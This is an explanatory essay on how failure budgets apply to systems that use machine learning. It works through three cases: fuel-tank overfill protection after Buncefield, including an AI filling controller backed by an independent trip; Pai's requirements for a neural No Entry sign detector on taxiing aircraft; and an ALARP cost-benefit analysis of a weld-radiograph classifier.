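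A change to the site can change which asset sets the strictest requirement. If the bund cracks and lets 2% of overflows reach the stream, protecting the environment requires a reduction by a factor of 1,000, and the trip is no longer good enough. The company can buy a better trip or repair the bund. Several bunds at Buncefield leaked badly at their joints, and staff had seen leaks in one of them before the fire.

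Another alarm can't replace the trip in this example. HSE allows an ordinary alarm and the operator who responds to it to count for a risk reduction factor of at most 10. It also supports a recommendation that no system depending on an operator be rated SIL 2 or higher.

The multiplication works only if the safeguards fail independently. In the example, a person elsewhere makes the mistake and the tank's operator corrects it. If the operator had forgotten to stop the filling, the same lapse might make them miss the alarm, and HSE warns that the alarm may then not count as a safeguard. If it doesn't count, the tank would overflow 0.5 times a year without a trip, and the risk reduction required to protect people would rise from a factor of 500 to 5,000. By the same reasoning, the three alarms at Buncefield shared a gauge, so they counted as one safeguard at most, and as none once the gauge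 had stuck.

Analysts can also overlook a cause. HSE reviewed a sample of companies' analyses and found that their lists of initial failures were incomplete, so the analyses may have underestimated how often the safeguards would have to work.

Maintenance can also use up the failure budget. A neighbouring tank at Buncefield operated without a working independent switch for at least nine months. Even if that switch had worked perfectly for the rest of a ten-year period, it would have been unavailable at least 7.5% of the time, whereas the trip in the example is allowed to be unavailable only 0.2% of the time.

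### How many alarms an operator can handle

An alarm is useful only if somebody can respond to it. Two documents guide most alarm systems in process plants: ISA-18.2, a standard from the International Society of Automation, and EEMUA 191, a guide from a British-based association of industrial equipment users. Both require an alarm to call for an action and to leave the operator enough time to take it. A message that a tank is half full, as planned, calls for no action, so it should be recorded in a log instead of raised as an alarm.

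EEMUA 191 also gives benchmarks for alarm load. In steady operation, an average of less than one alarm every ten minutes per operator is very likely to be acceptable, and more than one a minute is very likely to be unacceptable. ISA-18.2 treats more than ten alarms in ten minutes as an alarm flood. Nurses and doctors also get too many alerts in hospitals.

Alarm load also affects the tank's margin, because the 20 minutes in the earlier example assumed the operator was free to respond. Suppose each alarm takes four minutes to handle. At one alarm every ten minutes, the operator is busy 40% of the time and can usually turn to the tank quickly. If the tank's alarm is sixth in a queue, the operator reaches it after 20 minutes, when the allowance has run out. Prioritizing urgent alarms helps only if few alarms are urgent.

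On 24 July 1994, an explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, followed an alarm flood of this kind. After a lightning storm disrupted the plant, staff kept pumping liquid into a vessel whose outlet valve was shut, though the control system showed it as open. The liquid overflowed into the pipes leading to the refinery's flare, broke out and exploded. In the last 11 minutes before the explosion, two operators faced 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds.

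HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* lists the excessive number of alarms as one of several causes. The control screens also gave no overview of the process, and staff tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down. A more sensitive alarm wouldn't have solved any of these problems and would have given operators even more alarms to deal with.

Designers can reduce some of the load without moving the threshold. Fuel sloshes as it enters a tank, so a level close to the threshold may cross it many times in a minute. A common remedy is hysteresis, where the alarm starts at one level and clears at a lower one. An alarm that starts at 19.72 metres might clear only below 19.67, so ripples of a centimetre or two won't set it off again. *OperAItor* (2026), which describes language-model agents running a simulated chemical process, uses this method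 for all 22 plant alarms.

Designers also have to leave a gap between normal operation and the alarm, as they do with a reactor's trip. On a fuel tank, the gap allows for surges and warm weather. In one example, HSE puts the normal filling level another 0.2 metres below the alarm.

### Learned alarms and the independent trip

A predictive alarm estimates how long a tank will take to overflow and might sound when that time falls below 25 minutes. Unlike a fixed-level alarm, it would sound at a lower fuel level if the flow suddenly increased. But if the software calculates the flow from a stuck gauge, the result will be zero, as if the tank had stopped filling. The software needs a separate measurement, such as the flow in the pipeline, which the Buncefield supervisors couldn't see for two of their three lines.

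*Managing the unexpected* (2025) proposes using real-time data on how operators use the controls to predict when they might respond wrongly to an alarm. Plants already log manual interventions but rarely analyse them. At Buncefield, eight supervisors each used the alarms in their own way, and records of how often they let tanks fill past the alarm levels might have alerted a manager. A prediction made during an emergency would be harder to use, because someone has to be free to take over, and warning an overloaded operator would add another alarm.

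A learned system might also control the filling itself. In *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI*, Winther and Fredriksen (2025) argue that this can be done safely without proving the AI safe. They argue that such a proof would be hard because nobody can formally verify a large neural network in practice, and testing alone can't establish very high reliability. For example, to be 95% confident that a controller fails less than once in 10,000 fillings, a company would need about 30,000 representative fillings without a failure. Restricting the AI until its safety can be proved would remove much of its benefit.

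Winther and Fredriksen suggest leaving safety to a conventional trip that is independent of the AI. In their preferred design, a monitor checks the state of the plant in each control cycle and gives control either to the AI or to the plant's older control software. If both the monitor and the AI go wrong, the trip still acts. The company has to show that neither can interfere with the trip, but not that the AI makes good decisions. Bad decisions then lead to needless stops, which they regard as a problem of reliability rather than safety. The AI can even keep learning while it works.

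At plants with no independent trip, the company has to prove that the monitor will detect a problem early enough for the older software to prevent an accident. On a tank filling at 1 metre an hour, a monitor that acts 0.2 metres below the overfill level leaves 12 minutes, and the valves need 5. A process that becomes dangerous within seconds may not leave enough time.

The argument is convincing for a tank with a good trip, but needless stops still have some effect on safety. Every time the AI lets the fuel reach the trip, it relies on a device that sometimes fails. The trip in the earlier example faced 0.05 demands a year and failed once in 500 demands, which gives one overflow in 10,000 years. If an AI controller brought the fuel up to the trip once a year, the tank would overflow once in 500 years, or 20 times as often. The monitor and the older software are meant to keep such demands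 rare, so the company has to count them and check that the trip is reliable enough for that number.

Winther and Fredriksen leave out how people interact with the AI, and operators may come to depend on a learned alarm even if the safety analysis gives it no credit. HSE similarly warns that operators may start waiting for a prompt from software that helps them time a filling. The trip can also fail without anyone noticing. The switch at Buncefield was separate from the gauge, as the argument requires, and it still didn't work. If an AI controller fills tanks correctly for years, the trip never has to act, so only regular tests will reveal a fault. Staff also have to make sure each test leaves the trip working.

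## A learned sign detector that warns pilots on the ground

For a fuel tank, designers can assign the whole failure budget to a conventional trip, such as a float switch, and none to the AI that controls the filling. Conventional devices like this cannot recognise road signs, so designers of a system that reads signs may have to assign part of its failure budget to a neural network.

In *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, Ganesh Pai (2025) of KBR, a NASA contractor, works out how good such a network has to be. His example is a system that warns the crew when their aircraft taxis towards a No Entry sign. He starts from how often the warning may fail and derives requirements for the parts that produce it, but he doesn't build or test a network.

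### Why a missed sign counts as minor

A No Entry sign may keep aircraft from entering a one-way taxiway in the wrong direction or from turning onto a road. The protected assets are the people on board and anyone in the aircraft's way.

A camera on the aircraft films the scene ahead, and a neural network checks each image for a No Entry sign. If a confirmation rule counts enough detections in a window of 12 images, a controller alerts the cockpit. The controller can also apply the brakes, but Pai leaves braking out of his analysis.

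He takes the number 12 from *Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System* (Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues, 2024), whose design he adapts. The number depends on a top taxiing speed of 30 knots (15.4 metres a second), a deceleration of 6 metres per second squared, a pilot reaction time of 3 seconds, and a maximum detection distance of 85 metres. At top speed, the aircraft covers about 46 metres while the pilot reacts and another 20 while it brakes. This leaves 19 metres, or about 1.2 seconds, to detect the sign, which is enough time for 12 images at roughly ten a second.

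Aviation regulators rate a failure by its worst credible effect. A minor failure slightly reduces safety margins, slightly increases the crew's workload, or causes passengers discomfort. Regulators allow it a probability of up to 10⁻³ per flight hour. Pai keeps the earlier study's "minor" rating for a failed alert because pilots remain the main barrier. They look for the signs themselves and slow down, so the alert matters mostly when they are distracted.

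If a crew overlooks 1 sign in 1,000 and the system misses 1 in 5,000, both will miss the same sign once in five million, provided the failures are independent. But fog can hide a sign from the crew and the camera at once. Crews may also watch for signs less carefully once they are used to the alert, as the supervisors at Buncefield came to wait for their tank alarms. Either effect would make the pilots a weaker barrier than the rating assumes.

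### From the failure budget to six images in twelve

The alert can fail because of the detector (the network and the confirmation rule), the controller, the cockpit warning system, or other hardware. Pai divides the permitted failures among them with a fault tree, a diagram of how faults in the parts lead to a failure of the whole. The average flight lasts four hours, so the permitted rate of 10⁻³ per hour comes to 4 × 10⁻³ per flight. The detector's share is a tenth of that, 4 × 10⁻⁴. Since an average flight encounters two No Entry signs, Pai halves the share to 2 × 10⁻⁴, or one failure in 5,000. He calls this a budget per taxi operation, but the halving makes it a budget per sign.

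Aviation engineers don't usually give software a failure probability. They calculate such probabilities for hardware, which can fail at random. For software, they require a more rigorous development process when failure would have worse consequences. Like other software, a trained network that has stopped learning always gives the same answer for the same image. Pai argues that it still has a failure probability because the images it will receive are unpredictable. That probability is the share of those images it gets wrong.

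Write n for the number of images in a window, k for the number of hits needed to confirm a sign, and p for the chance that the network misses the sign in any one image. The detector fails when it misses the sign in at least n − k + 1 images. If the misses are independent, the binomial formula gives

P(failure) = Σ C(n, m) × pᵐ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵐ, summed from m = n − k + 1 to n,

where C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m images out of n. Pai sets k at 6 and p at no more than 10%, so the detector fails if it misses the sign in seven or more of the 12 images. At a 10% miss rate, the probability of this is

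792 × 0.1⁷ × 0.9⁵ + 495 × 0.1⁸ × 0.9⁴ + … ≈ 5.0 × 10⁻⁵,

or about 1 in 20,000. That is a quarter of the budget, even though the network misses the sign in one image out of ten.

When the rule requires fewer hits, the network can have a higher miss rate and still meet the budget. The highest miss rate that meets it is about 17.7% with five hits, 12.4% with six, and 8.7% with seven. Pai requires a miss rate of at most 10% with six hits, which leaves a margin of 2.4 percentage points, much as reactor engineers keep the trip setpoint below the analytical limit.

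The calculated failure probability also depends on the formula. Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues used the Poisson distribution, which approximates the binomial when events are rare, and chose five hits with a miss rate of up to 19%. Under the binomial formula, that combination fails with a probability of about 4 × 10⁻⁴, twice the budget.

Pai writes his results as ten requirements. Several express the same limit in two ways, as a maximum for misses and as a minimum for detections.

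| What the requirement covers | Limit |
|---|---|
| The whole detector, per taxi operation | Misses a sign with a probability below 0.0002; detects it with a probability of at least 0.9998 |
| The confirmation rule | Confirms a sign at six or more hits; rejects it at seven or more misses |
| The network, per image in use | Misses at most 10%; detects at least 90%; has a true error rate of at most 12.4% |
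| The network, per window of 12 | Has a miss ratio of at most 18.7% |
| The network, in tests | Misses at most 10%; detects at least 90% |

The miss ratio is the average number of misses in a window plus one standard deviation, divided by 12. The limit allows two misses in a window but not three. A network with a miss rate of exactly 10% would have three or more misses in about 11% of windows, even if misses were independent from one image to the next. The limit could therefore help engineers notice a deteriorating network, but it would be a poor pass/fail test for individual windows.

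### Why the test needs 26,393 images

Pai chooses the number of test images with Hoeffding's inequality, which holds whatever the distribution of the data:

N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

Here ε is the largest acceptable gap between the measured miss rate and the true one, and δ is the highest acceptable chance that the gap is larger than ε. The detector stays within its budget if its true miss rate is at most 12.4%, which is 2.4 points above the required 10%. Pai multiplies this margin by a safety factor of 0.5, so ε is 0.012. He sets δ at 0.001 to match the order of magnitude of the permitted failure rate. The formula then gives 26,393 images. If the network misses the sign in 10% of them, engineers can be at least 99.9% confident that its true miss rate is no higher than 11.2%, which is below the 12.4% limit.

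The safety factor accounts for most of the sample, because halving ε quadruples N. Without the safety factor, about 6,600 images would be enough. Demanding more confidence increases the sample much less, and even a δ of one in a million wouldn't quite double it. Pai notes that Hoeffding's inequality is pessimistic and that other methods may need fewer images. The normal approximation, for example, would need about 6,800 for the same ε and δ.

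The images must be independent and representative of what the camera will film. Twelve successive images of one sign don't count as 12 independent samples. Representative images are also hard to get. In a related project, *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023), Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues generated their images with two flight simulators. Their requirements cover three American airports, four kinds of weather, and distances of 10 to 16 metres from the sign. One of their networks achieved an average precision of 100% on its test images. That result would be weak evidence for Pai's system, because an aircraft at 30 knots needs about 20 metres to stop even if the pilot reacts instantly, which is farther than the requirements cover.

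### When the misses come together

The 12 images show one sign in the same light over little more than a second, so dirt that covers the sign in the first image will also cover it in the twelfth. The binomial formula, however, treats the images as 12 independent chances to detect the sign.

In the extreme case, the images are fully correlated, so the network detects the sign in all 12 or in none. The detector then fails with a probability of 10%, which is 500 times the budget, instead of 5 × 10⁻⁵. Changing the confirmation threshold wouldn't help, because requiring one hit or 12 would give the same result.

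A much milder correlation can also push the failure rate over the budget. Suppose 1 sign in 100 is hard to read. The network misses these signs in 80% of images and the others in 9.3%, so its average miss rate is still 10%. The detector would fail at 98% of the hard signs, or about 1% of all signs, which is 49 times the budget. A test on 26,393 unrelated images wouldn't expose the problem, because it measures how often the network misses a sign but not whether it misses the same sign in image after image.

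The failures can also recur from day to day, because the network gives the same output for the same input. A crew that taxis past the same hard-to-detect sign every morning in similar light may never get an alert there.

Pai concedes that successive images aren't independent and that his detector doesn't satisfy the formula's conditions. But he says he uses the formula only to set requirements, which meet the budget by construction. Engineers who later check a real detector must use correlated images and may not assume independence. He also argues that random failure lies between a network that is always right and one that is always wrong. On this view, any network that engineers have shown to meet the requirements will also meet the budget.

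This defence works only if the engineers check that the whole detector meets its requirement of at most 1 failure in 5,000. The per-image requirements guarantee this limit only when the images are independent. If the images are correlated, a network can meet every per-image requirement and still fail on one sign in ten.

To check the whole detector, engineers need to test it on complete approaches to a sign. By the calculation that gave 59 instruments for a reactor, they would need about 15,000 independent approaches without a failure to be 95% confident that the detector is within its budget, or about 24,000 if one failed. Pai doesn't give a figure for this test, which would be much harder to run than one on separate images. His derivation is a good way to choose a first design, but engineers need to test complete approaches before they can claim that the design meets its budget.

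Even that result could become outdated. Pai warns that the miss rate may drift as the images change over time, for instance if an airline starts flying to snowier airports. Designers therefore have to describe the conditions the detector is meant for and consider how long those conditions will last.

### What happens when there is no sign

Pai analyses only approaches where a No Entry sign is present and assumes that nothing else in view could be mistaken for one. He acknowledges that leaving out false detections makes his requirements too optimistic.

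Suppose the network wrongly reports a sign in 5% of the images that don't contain one. If these errors are independent, the probability of at least six in a given window of 12 images is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, or 1 in 90,000. Ten minutes of taxiing at ten images a second produces 6,000 images, or 500 separate windows, so the chance of at least one false alert is about 0.55%, or one taxi in 180. If the software checks the latest 12 images every time a new one arrives, the windows overlap and the chance rises to as much as 3%. An airline with 1,000 such taxis a day could expect between 5 and 30 false alerts.

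Correlation also makes false alerts more likely, because a billboard that looks like a No Entry sign in one image will probably look like one in the next. If errors within each window were fully correlated, 5% of the windows would produce a false alert, or about 25 in ten minutes. The crew would soon learn to ignore the system, since they pass only two real signs on an average flight.

The following table shows how raising the confirmation threshold reduces one type of error but increases the other. It assumes independent images, a miss rate of 10% and a false-detection rate of 5%.

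| Hits needed out of 12 | Chance of missing a sign | Chance of a false alert per window |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 in 6 million | 1 in 450 |
| 5 | 1 in 290,000 | 1 in 5,400 |
| 6 | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 90,000 |
| 7 | 1 in 1,850 | 1 in 2 million |
| 8 | 1 in 230 | 1 in 62 million |

The budget allows one missed sign in 5,000, so thresholds of four, five and six all satisfy it. Six is the best of these because it gives the fewest false alerts.

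### If the system could brake

A presentation by the Technical University of Munich (TUM) lists these levels of rigour for developing aircraft software: D for minor failures, C for major, B for hazardous and A for catastrophic. Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues assign level D to a sign reader that only informs the pilot and level C to one that can trigger automatic braking. A reader that guides an aircraft without a pilot needs level B or A.

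The failure budget would shrink as well. If it fell by a factor of 100, to 2 × 10⁻⁶, the highest acceptable miss rate with six hits needed would drop from 12.4% to about 6.1%. If the engineers couldn't improve the network, they could lower the threshold to four hits, but this would make false confirmations about 200 times as common. Each one would now stop the aircraft, perhaps injuring people on board, rather than just making a pilot look up, so false confirmations would need their own strict budget.

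Automatic braking gains time because the system doesn't have to wait three seconds for the pilot. It would leave about 65 metres for detection instead of 19, enough for around 41 images. That many images could make both errors extremely rare if they were independent, but a dirty sign is dirty in every image, so 41 images of it aren't much better than 12.

Designers could instead set two thresholds, like the alarm and the trip on the factory fan. The system might raise an alert at six hits and apply the brakes at nine. At nine hits, the chance of braking for no reason would be less than one in two billion per window, again assuming independence. However, the system would fail to brake at about 1 sign in 39. That might be acceptable if the crew still got the alert and were watching for signs themselves. Without a crew, the braking threshold alone would have to meet the budget for missed signs.

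A second network can also reduce unnecessary braking. Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues built their level C system with two networks of different designs, which different people developed in different programming languages and trained on images from different simulators. A monitor blocks the output unless both networks report the same kind of sign in roughly the same place. The area where their two boxes overlap must be at least 32% of the total area the boxes cover. The researchers chose this value so that the output would be available more than 95% of the time, whereas Pai starts from how often a system may fail.

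Requiring agreement makes missed signs more likely. If each network independently misses the sign in 10% of images, at least one misses it in 19%. With Pai's rule of six hits in 12, the pair would fail at about 0.29% of signs, or 14 times his budget. For an alert, it may be better to count a hit when either network detects the sign, which lowers the miss rate per image to 1% but allows more false alerts. Requiring agreement makes more sense for braking, provided the crew still has an alert that doesn't require it. Neither arrangement helps much when fog hides the sign from the camera.

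### What regulators ask for

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) classifies AI partly by how much it does without a person. Under the scheme in EASA (2026), a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, the alert would be level 1, which covers assistance to people. Automatic braking would probably be level 2, which covers systems that act under human oversight. Level 3 covers systems that may operate with little or no human intervention.

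EASA expects developers to show that a system works safely and reliably under the conditions they have declared for it, and to link this evidence to the aircraft's safety assessment. They also have to show that their data are representative and plan how to detect drift after the system enters service. EASA also says that putting a person "in the loop" isn't enough, and asks whether the person's expected role is realistic. For the sign detector, this means checking that a distracted pilot would notice the alert, react within three seconds and brake to a stop within 20 metres, as the design assumes.

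Much of this is still at the proposal stage. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. In June 2026, it released a draft of further guidance that includes level 3 and invited comments until 12 August (EASA, 2026).

The US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA's) *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* requires developers to show that an AI system is safe before anyone uses it in aviation. The FAA distinguishes between systems that stay fixed after training and those that keep learning, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft*. Systems that keep learning may get worse in use and no longer be as safe as developers showed. Pai's method applies only to fixed networks, since a miss rate measured before a network changes may not hold afterwards.

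Pai writes that EASA's 2024 guidance on machine learning doesn't explain how to turn a failure budget into requirements for a model. Parts of his work have informed a joint committee of two standards bodies, EUROCAE and SAE, whose members include regulators. The committee was still drafting its standard when he published his paper.

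## An image classifier that inspects welds

The sign detector's designers could start from a failure rate that aviation regulators allow. Designers of a weld classifier may have no such figure, but they can compare the effort of checking a weld with the harm a missed defect could cause. Defects in the welds of a pipeline or pressure vessel can grow until the steel leaks or bursts. An inspector may take several minutes to check each radiograph (X-ray image) for defects, while a classifier takes almost no time.

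In *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?*, Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues (2025) ask when a company should use a classifier to inspect welds. The researchers come from the Alan Turing Institute, HSE and three British universities. ALARP means "as low as reasonably practicable", the level to which British law expects companies to reduce risks. A company has to keep reducing a risk until the money, time and effort needed to reduce it further would be out of proportion to the safety gained.

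### Three inspection policies

The researchers trained a neural network to sort radiographs into four classes: sound welds, cracks, porosity (trapped gas bubbles) and lack of penetration (weld metal that doesn't reach the full depth of the joint). They tested it on 246 radiographs.

| Classifier's answer | Weld is sound | Weld has a crack | Weld has porosity | Weld lacks penetration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
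| Called sound | 72 | 2 | 7 | 0 |
| Called crack | 1 | 62 | 0 | 0 |
| Called porosity | 4 | 0 | 37 | 0 |
| Called lack of penetration | 0 | 0 | 1 | 60 |

The most serious errors are the nine defective welds that the classifier called sound, because nobody would repair them.

Di Francesco and colleagues compare three policies. Under the manual policy, an inspector who never makes a mistake reads every radiograph for £350. Under the automatic policy, the company repairs whatever the classifier reports. Under the hybrid policy, the inspector checks only the welds that the classifier labels as cracked or lacking penetration, the two more serious defects.

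A repair costs £1,000 for a crack, £3,000 for lack of penetration and £500 for porosity. About three quarters of failures are minor, such as leaks, and cost £50,000 on average. The rest are major, such as ruptures, and cost £240,000 on average. The mean cost of a failure is therefore 0.75 × 50,000 + 0.25 × 240,000, or £97,500. Missing lack of penetration costs this amount, missing a crack costs half of it, and missing porosity costs a tenth of it.

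To allow for the small test, the researchers in effect add one imaginary radiograph to every cell of the table before they estimate the error rates. The classifier's average miss rate for cracks becomes 3 in 68 (4.4%) instead of 2 in 64 (3.1%). These are the resulting costs per radiograph, to the nearest pound:

| True state | Manual | Automatic | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | £350 | £93 | £44 |
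| Crack | £1,350 | £3,156 | £3,441 |
| Porosity | £850 | £2,424 | £2,283 |
| Lack of penetration | £3,350 | £4,502 | £4,825 |

The manual policy is cheapest for every kind of defect and the hybrid is cheapest for sound welds, so the best choice depends on the share of welds that are sound. If all the defects are cracks, the hybrid saves £306 on each sound weld compared with the manual policy but costs £2,091 more on each cracked one, so it is cheaper overall when more than 2,091/(2,091 + 306), or 87.2%, of welds are sound. This threshold is 82.4% if all the defects are porosity and about 84.5% for an equal mix of the three defects.

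The porosity costs are about 12% higher than the test results and stated prices imply, and correcting them would lower the 82.4% to about 79%. In the last row, £1,523 of the automatic policy's cost comes from one imaginary miss, since the classifier missed none of the 60 real cases. Without the imaginary cases, the automatic policy would cost £3,000, less than the manual one. But catching all 60 shows only that the classifier probably catches at least 95% of these defects, and it has to miss fewer than about 1 in 270 to be cheaper than the inspector.

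The hybrid policy also catches no more defects than the automatic policy. Its inspector sees only welds that the automatic policy would have repaired anyway, so the checks prevent needless repairs, but a cracked weld that the classifier classifies as sound goes into service under both policies.

### A threshold for a single weld

Di Francesco and colleagues compare fixed policies and don't look for the best cutoff, but their prices are enough to derive one. Write p for the probability that a weld is cracked. Leaving it alone has an expected cost of £48,750 × p. Having it inspected costs £350, plus £1,000 × p for the repair if the inspector finds a crack. Inspection is cheaper when

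p > 350 / (48,750 − 1,000) ≈ 0.73%,

or about 1 in 136. If a failure costs ten times as much, the threshold falls to 350 / (487,500 − 1,000), or about 0.07%. The same calculation gives a different threshold for each defect.

| Defect | Cost of a miss | Inspect above | Inspect above, if failure costs ten times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crack | £48,750 | 0.73% | 0.07% |
| Lack of penetration | £97,500 | 0.37% | 0.04% |
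| Porosity | £9,750 | 3.8% | 0.36% |

These prices include £48,750 for every missed crack, even one that never causes a failure. If only one missed crack in ten cost that much, the threshold would be 9%. The threshold therefore depends as much on an engineer's estimate of how often cracks grow as on the price of a failure.

There is also an upper threshold, above which it is cheaper for the company to repair the weld for £1,000 without inspecting it. Inspecting first costs £350 + £1,000 × p, which is less than £1,000 only if p is below 65%. The best rule is to pass the weld below 0.73%, inspect it between 0.73% and 65%, and repair it above 65%. A doctor faces the same kind of choice among withholding treatment, testing and treating.

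The hybrid policy uses neither threshold. It requires an inspection even when the classifier gives a 99% probability of a crack, and it passes a weld that the classifier only narrowly labels sound. Suppose 50 of 1,000 welds are cracked. At the estimated error rates, the classifier would label about 858 welds sound, including an average of 2.2 cracked ones. Inspecting all 858 would cost about £300,000 and avoid about £105,000 in losses. If half of the missed cracks were among the 86 of these welds with the lowest classifier confidence, inspecting only those 86 would cost about £30,000 and avoid about £53,000 in losses.

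Testing would have to show whether a real classifier's uncertainty is this informative. Its scores would also have to be calibrated at very low probabilities, and a test with only 64 cracked welds can't establish that 0.7% of the welds given a score of 0.7% are cracked.

### If the inspector makes mistakes

Di Francesco and colleagues acknowledge that a perfect inspector is unrealistic. They chose one because it is the hardest benchmark for the classifier to beat, and their method can use a real error rate instead.

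The assumption strongly affects the results. At their prices, a cracked weld costs £1,350 under the manual policy, plus £47,750 times the inspector's miss rate. If inspectors miss more than about 3.8% of cracks, the automatic policy is cheaper even for cracked welds. People who read radiographs all day could plausibly miss that many, and the US Air Force's crack inspectors in the 1970s varied enormously in their judgements.

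A fallible inspector also makes the hybrid policy worse, because he can overrule the classifier when it is right. If he dismisses 10% of the cracks sent to him, the hybrid policy misses about 14% of all cracks, compared with 4.4% for the automatic policy. The single-weld threshold rises only from 0.73% to 0.81%, because it is set by comparing an inspection with doing nothing.

### Gross disproportion

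The break-even points above treat a pound spent on inspection and a pound of expected harm as equal, but British safety law gives more weight to the harm. In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), the Court of Appeal held that an owner may refuse a safety measure only if there is a "gross disproportion" between the sacrifice and the risk. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* contrasts this with ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which recommends a measure only if its benefits exceed its costs. Under ALARP, a company may have to adopt a measure whose costs exceed its benefits.

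Companies express the permitted excess as a disproportion factor. HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* gives the example of a chemical plant that will run for 25 years, with a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of an explosion that would kill 20 people and injure 340. Preventing the explosion is worth £9,283 in avoided casualties, but with a factor of 10 the company might have to spend about £93,000.

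The courts haven't said which factor to use. HSE lists rules of thumb that go back to its evidence to the 1987 inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station: up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public, and 10 for high risks to the public. The table applies these factors to the welds, assuming all the defects are cracks.

| Disproportion factor | Share of sound welds above which the hybrid may replace manual inspection | Inspect a weld if the chance of a crack exceeds |
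|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary break-even) | 87.2% | 0.73% |
| 2 | 93.3% | 0.36% |
| 3 | 95.4% | 0.24% |
| 10 | 98.6% | 0.07% |

A factor of 10 has the same effect on the single-weld threshold as a tenfold increase in the cost of a failure. The table overstates the effect somewhat because it treats the whole cost of a failure as harm to people. HSE applies the factor only to safety benefits and subtracts avoided damage to the company's own plant from the cost of the measure. Di Francesco and colleagues don't separate harm to people from damage to the plant, so a company would have to do this before using their method in a legal argument, just as the owner of a fuel tank needs separate targets for people and equipment.

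Their test for ALARP is also weaker than HSE's. They say a classifier's risk is ALARP when further testing would cost more than it is worth, which corresponds to a factor of 1. HSE's reading can be disputed, though. SHP's *Legislation and proportionality*, an article in a health and safety magazine, points out that *Edwards* was a personal-injury claim, not a criminal case, and that it predates the Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974.

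A company that already inspects its welds manually faces another obstacle, because HSE says the law rules out "a less protected but significantly cheaper option". Under HSE's checklist, companies can't use cost-benefit analysis to abandon good practice unless the alternative is at least as effective. No classifier can meet that condition if the inspectors are perfect, so a company that wants to replace them has to measure how often they make mistakes. If they miss 10% of cracks and the classifier misses 4.4%, the classifier may be safer as well as cheaper.

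Regulators accept automation in some inspections. *Assessing the costs and benefits of health and safety interventions in rail* (Godfrey and Hines, 2026), a letter from Britain's rail regulator, cites a Network Rail standard that reduced manual track inspections by using automated technology. According to the letter, the regulator found in 2025 that rail companies were inconsistent in how they tested what was reasonably practicable. Since then, Network Rail has used a new cost-benefit tool to reject changes to train-protection equipment and to support better control of trackside vegetation.

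### Putting a value on a life

An average major failure in the weld example costs £240,000. HSE's checklist values preventing one death at £1,336,800 in 2003 prices, so that average can't include many deaths. An engineer who wants to protect people near the weld has to add the harm to them to the cost of a failure.

The Regulatory Policy Committee's *How should Government choose between different life-saving policy options?* (2025) explains that the £1.3 million value reflects what society would pay for a small change in the probability of a death. It doesn't mean that anyone could buy the right to kill a particular person for that amount. If 100,000 people would each pay £13.37 to reduce their own risk by 1 in 100,000, together they would pay about £1,336,800 to prevent one expected death.

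Governments also use quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs. One QALY is a year of life in perfect health, which the UK Treasury values at £70,000 in its guidance (2020/21 prices). Ignoring any discount for later years, a death that takes away 40 healthy years is valued at £2.8 million, and one that takes away 8 is valued at £560,000.

If one failure in ten would kill somebody, and we still assume that a missed crack costs half as much as a full failure, then the threshold for inspecting a weld depends on how the company values a death.

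| Value of preventing the death | Inspect if the chance of a crack exceeds |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.73% |
| £560,000 (8 QALYs) | 0.46% |
| £1,336,800 (HSE, 2003) | 0.31% |
| £2.8 million (40 QALYs) | 0.19% |
| £1,336,800, with a disproportion factor of 10 | 0.05% |

The choice of factor can affect the threshold more than the value does. Doubling HSE's figure would lower the threshold from 0.31% to 0.19%, while a factor of 10 would lower it to 0.05%. The figure also needs updating, because HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which HSE has since withdrawn, put the value at about £1.65 million in 2008.

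One objection to these valuations is that QALYs would justify fewer inspections at a care home than at a school, because the residents have fewer years to lose. The Regulatory Policy Committee notes that QALYs can undervalue treatments for disabled and older people and may leave out dignity and independence, and that the quality ratings often come from surveys or models. Government bodies also disagree about how much a QALY is worth. NICE, which assesses medical treatments for the National Health Service, generally uses £20,000 to £30,000.

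Values based on what people would pay raise another problem, because richer people can pay more. Pega, Momen and colleagues (2026), in *Valuing reductions in the risk of death in benefit–cost analyses*, say that analysts must therefore also examine how benefits and costs fall on different populations. If a company used local incomes to value deaths, it would inspect identical pipelines less often in poorer countries. Multiplying a value by the number of deaths also treats one accident that kills ten people the same as ten accidents that kill one each, but HSE says that society is more averse to the single accident.

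These are good reasons to argue about the figure, but a company can't avoid choosing one, because every threshold implies one. In the example above, a company that inspects only when the chance of a crack exceeds 0.73% has valued the possible death at zero.

### When more testing is worth its price

An inspection is worth buying when its result could change the decision. *On robust risk-based active-learning algorithms for enhanced decision support* (2022) applies this to monitoring structures with the rule that an inspection is justified if the expected value of perfect information exceeds its price. For a weld with a 2% chance of a crack, the company expects to lose £975 by passing it and would spend £1,000 by repairing it. If the company knew whether the weld was cracked, it would spend an average of £20, so the information is worth £955. At a 0.1% chance of a crack, the information is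 worth only about £48, which doesn't justify a £350 inspection.

Di Francesco and colleagues apply the same idea to the classifier itself. They first find the cheapest policy given the results of the test on 246 radiographs. Then they suppose the classifier's true error rates were known, find the cheapest policy for each possible set of rates, and average the costs. The difference between this average and the first policy's cost is the most that further testing could be worth.

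Further testing is worth nothing for sound welds, because no plausible result would change the choice of the hybrid policy. It is worth the most for lack of penetration, up to £5,107 for a project with 100 radiographs, because the costs of the policies are close enough for new evidence to change their order. The researchers conclude that companies should test where the result could affect a decision, which isn't always where they are least certain.

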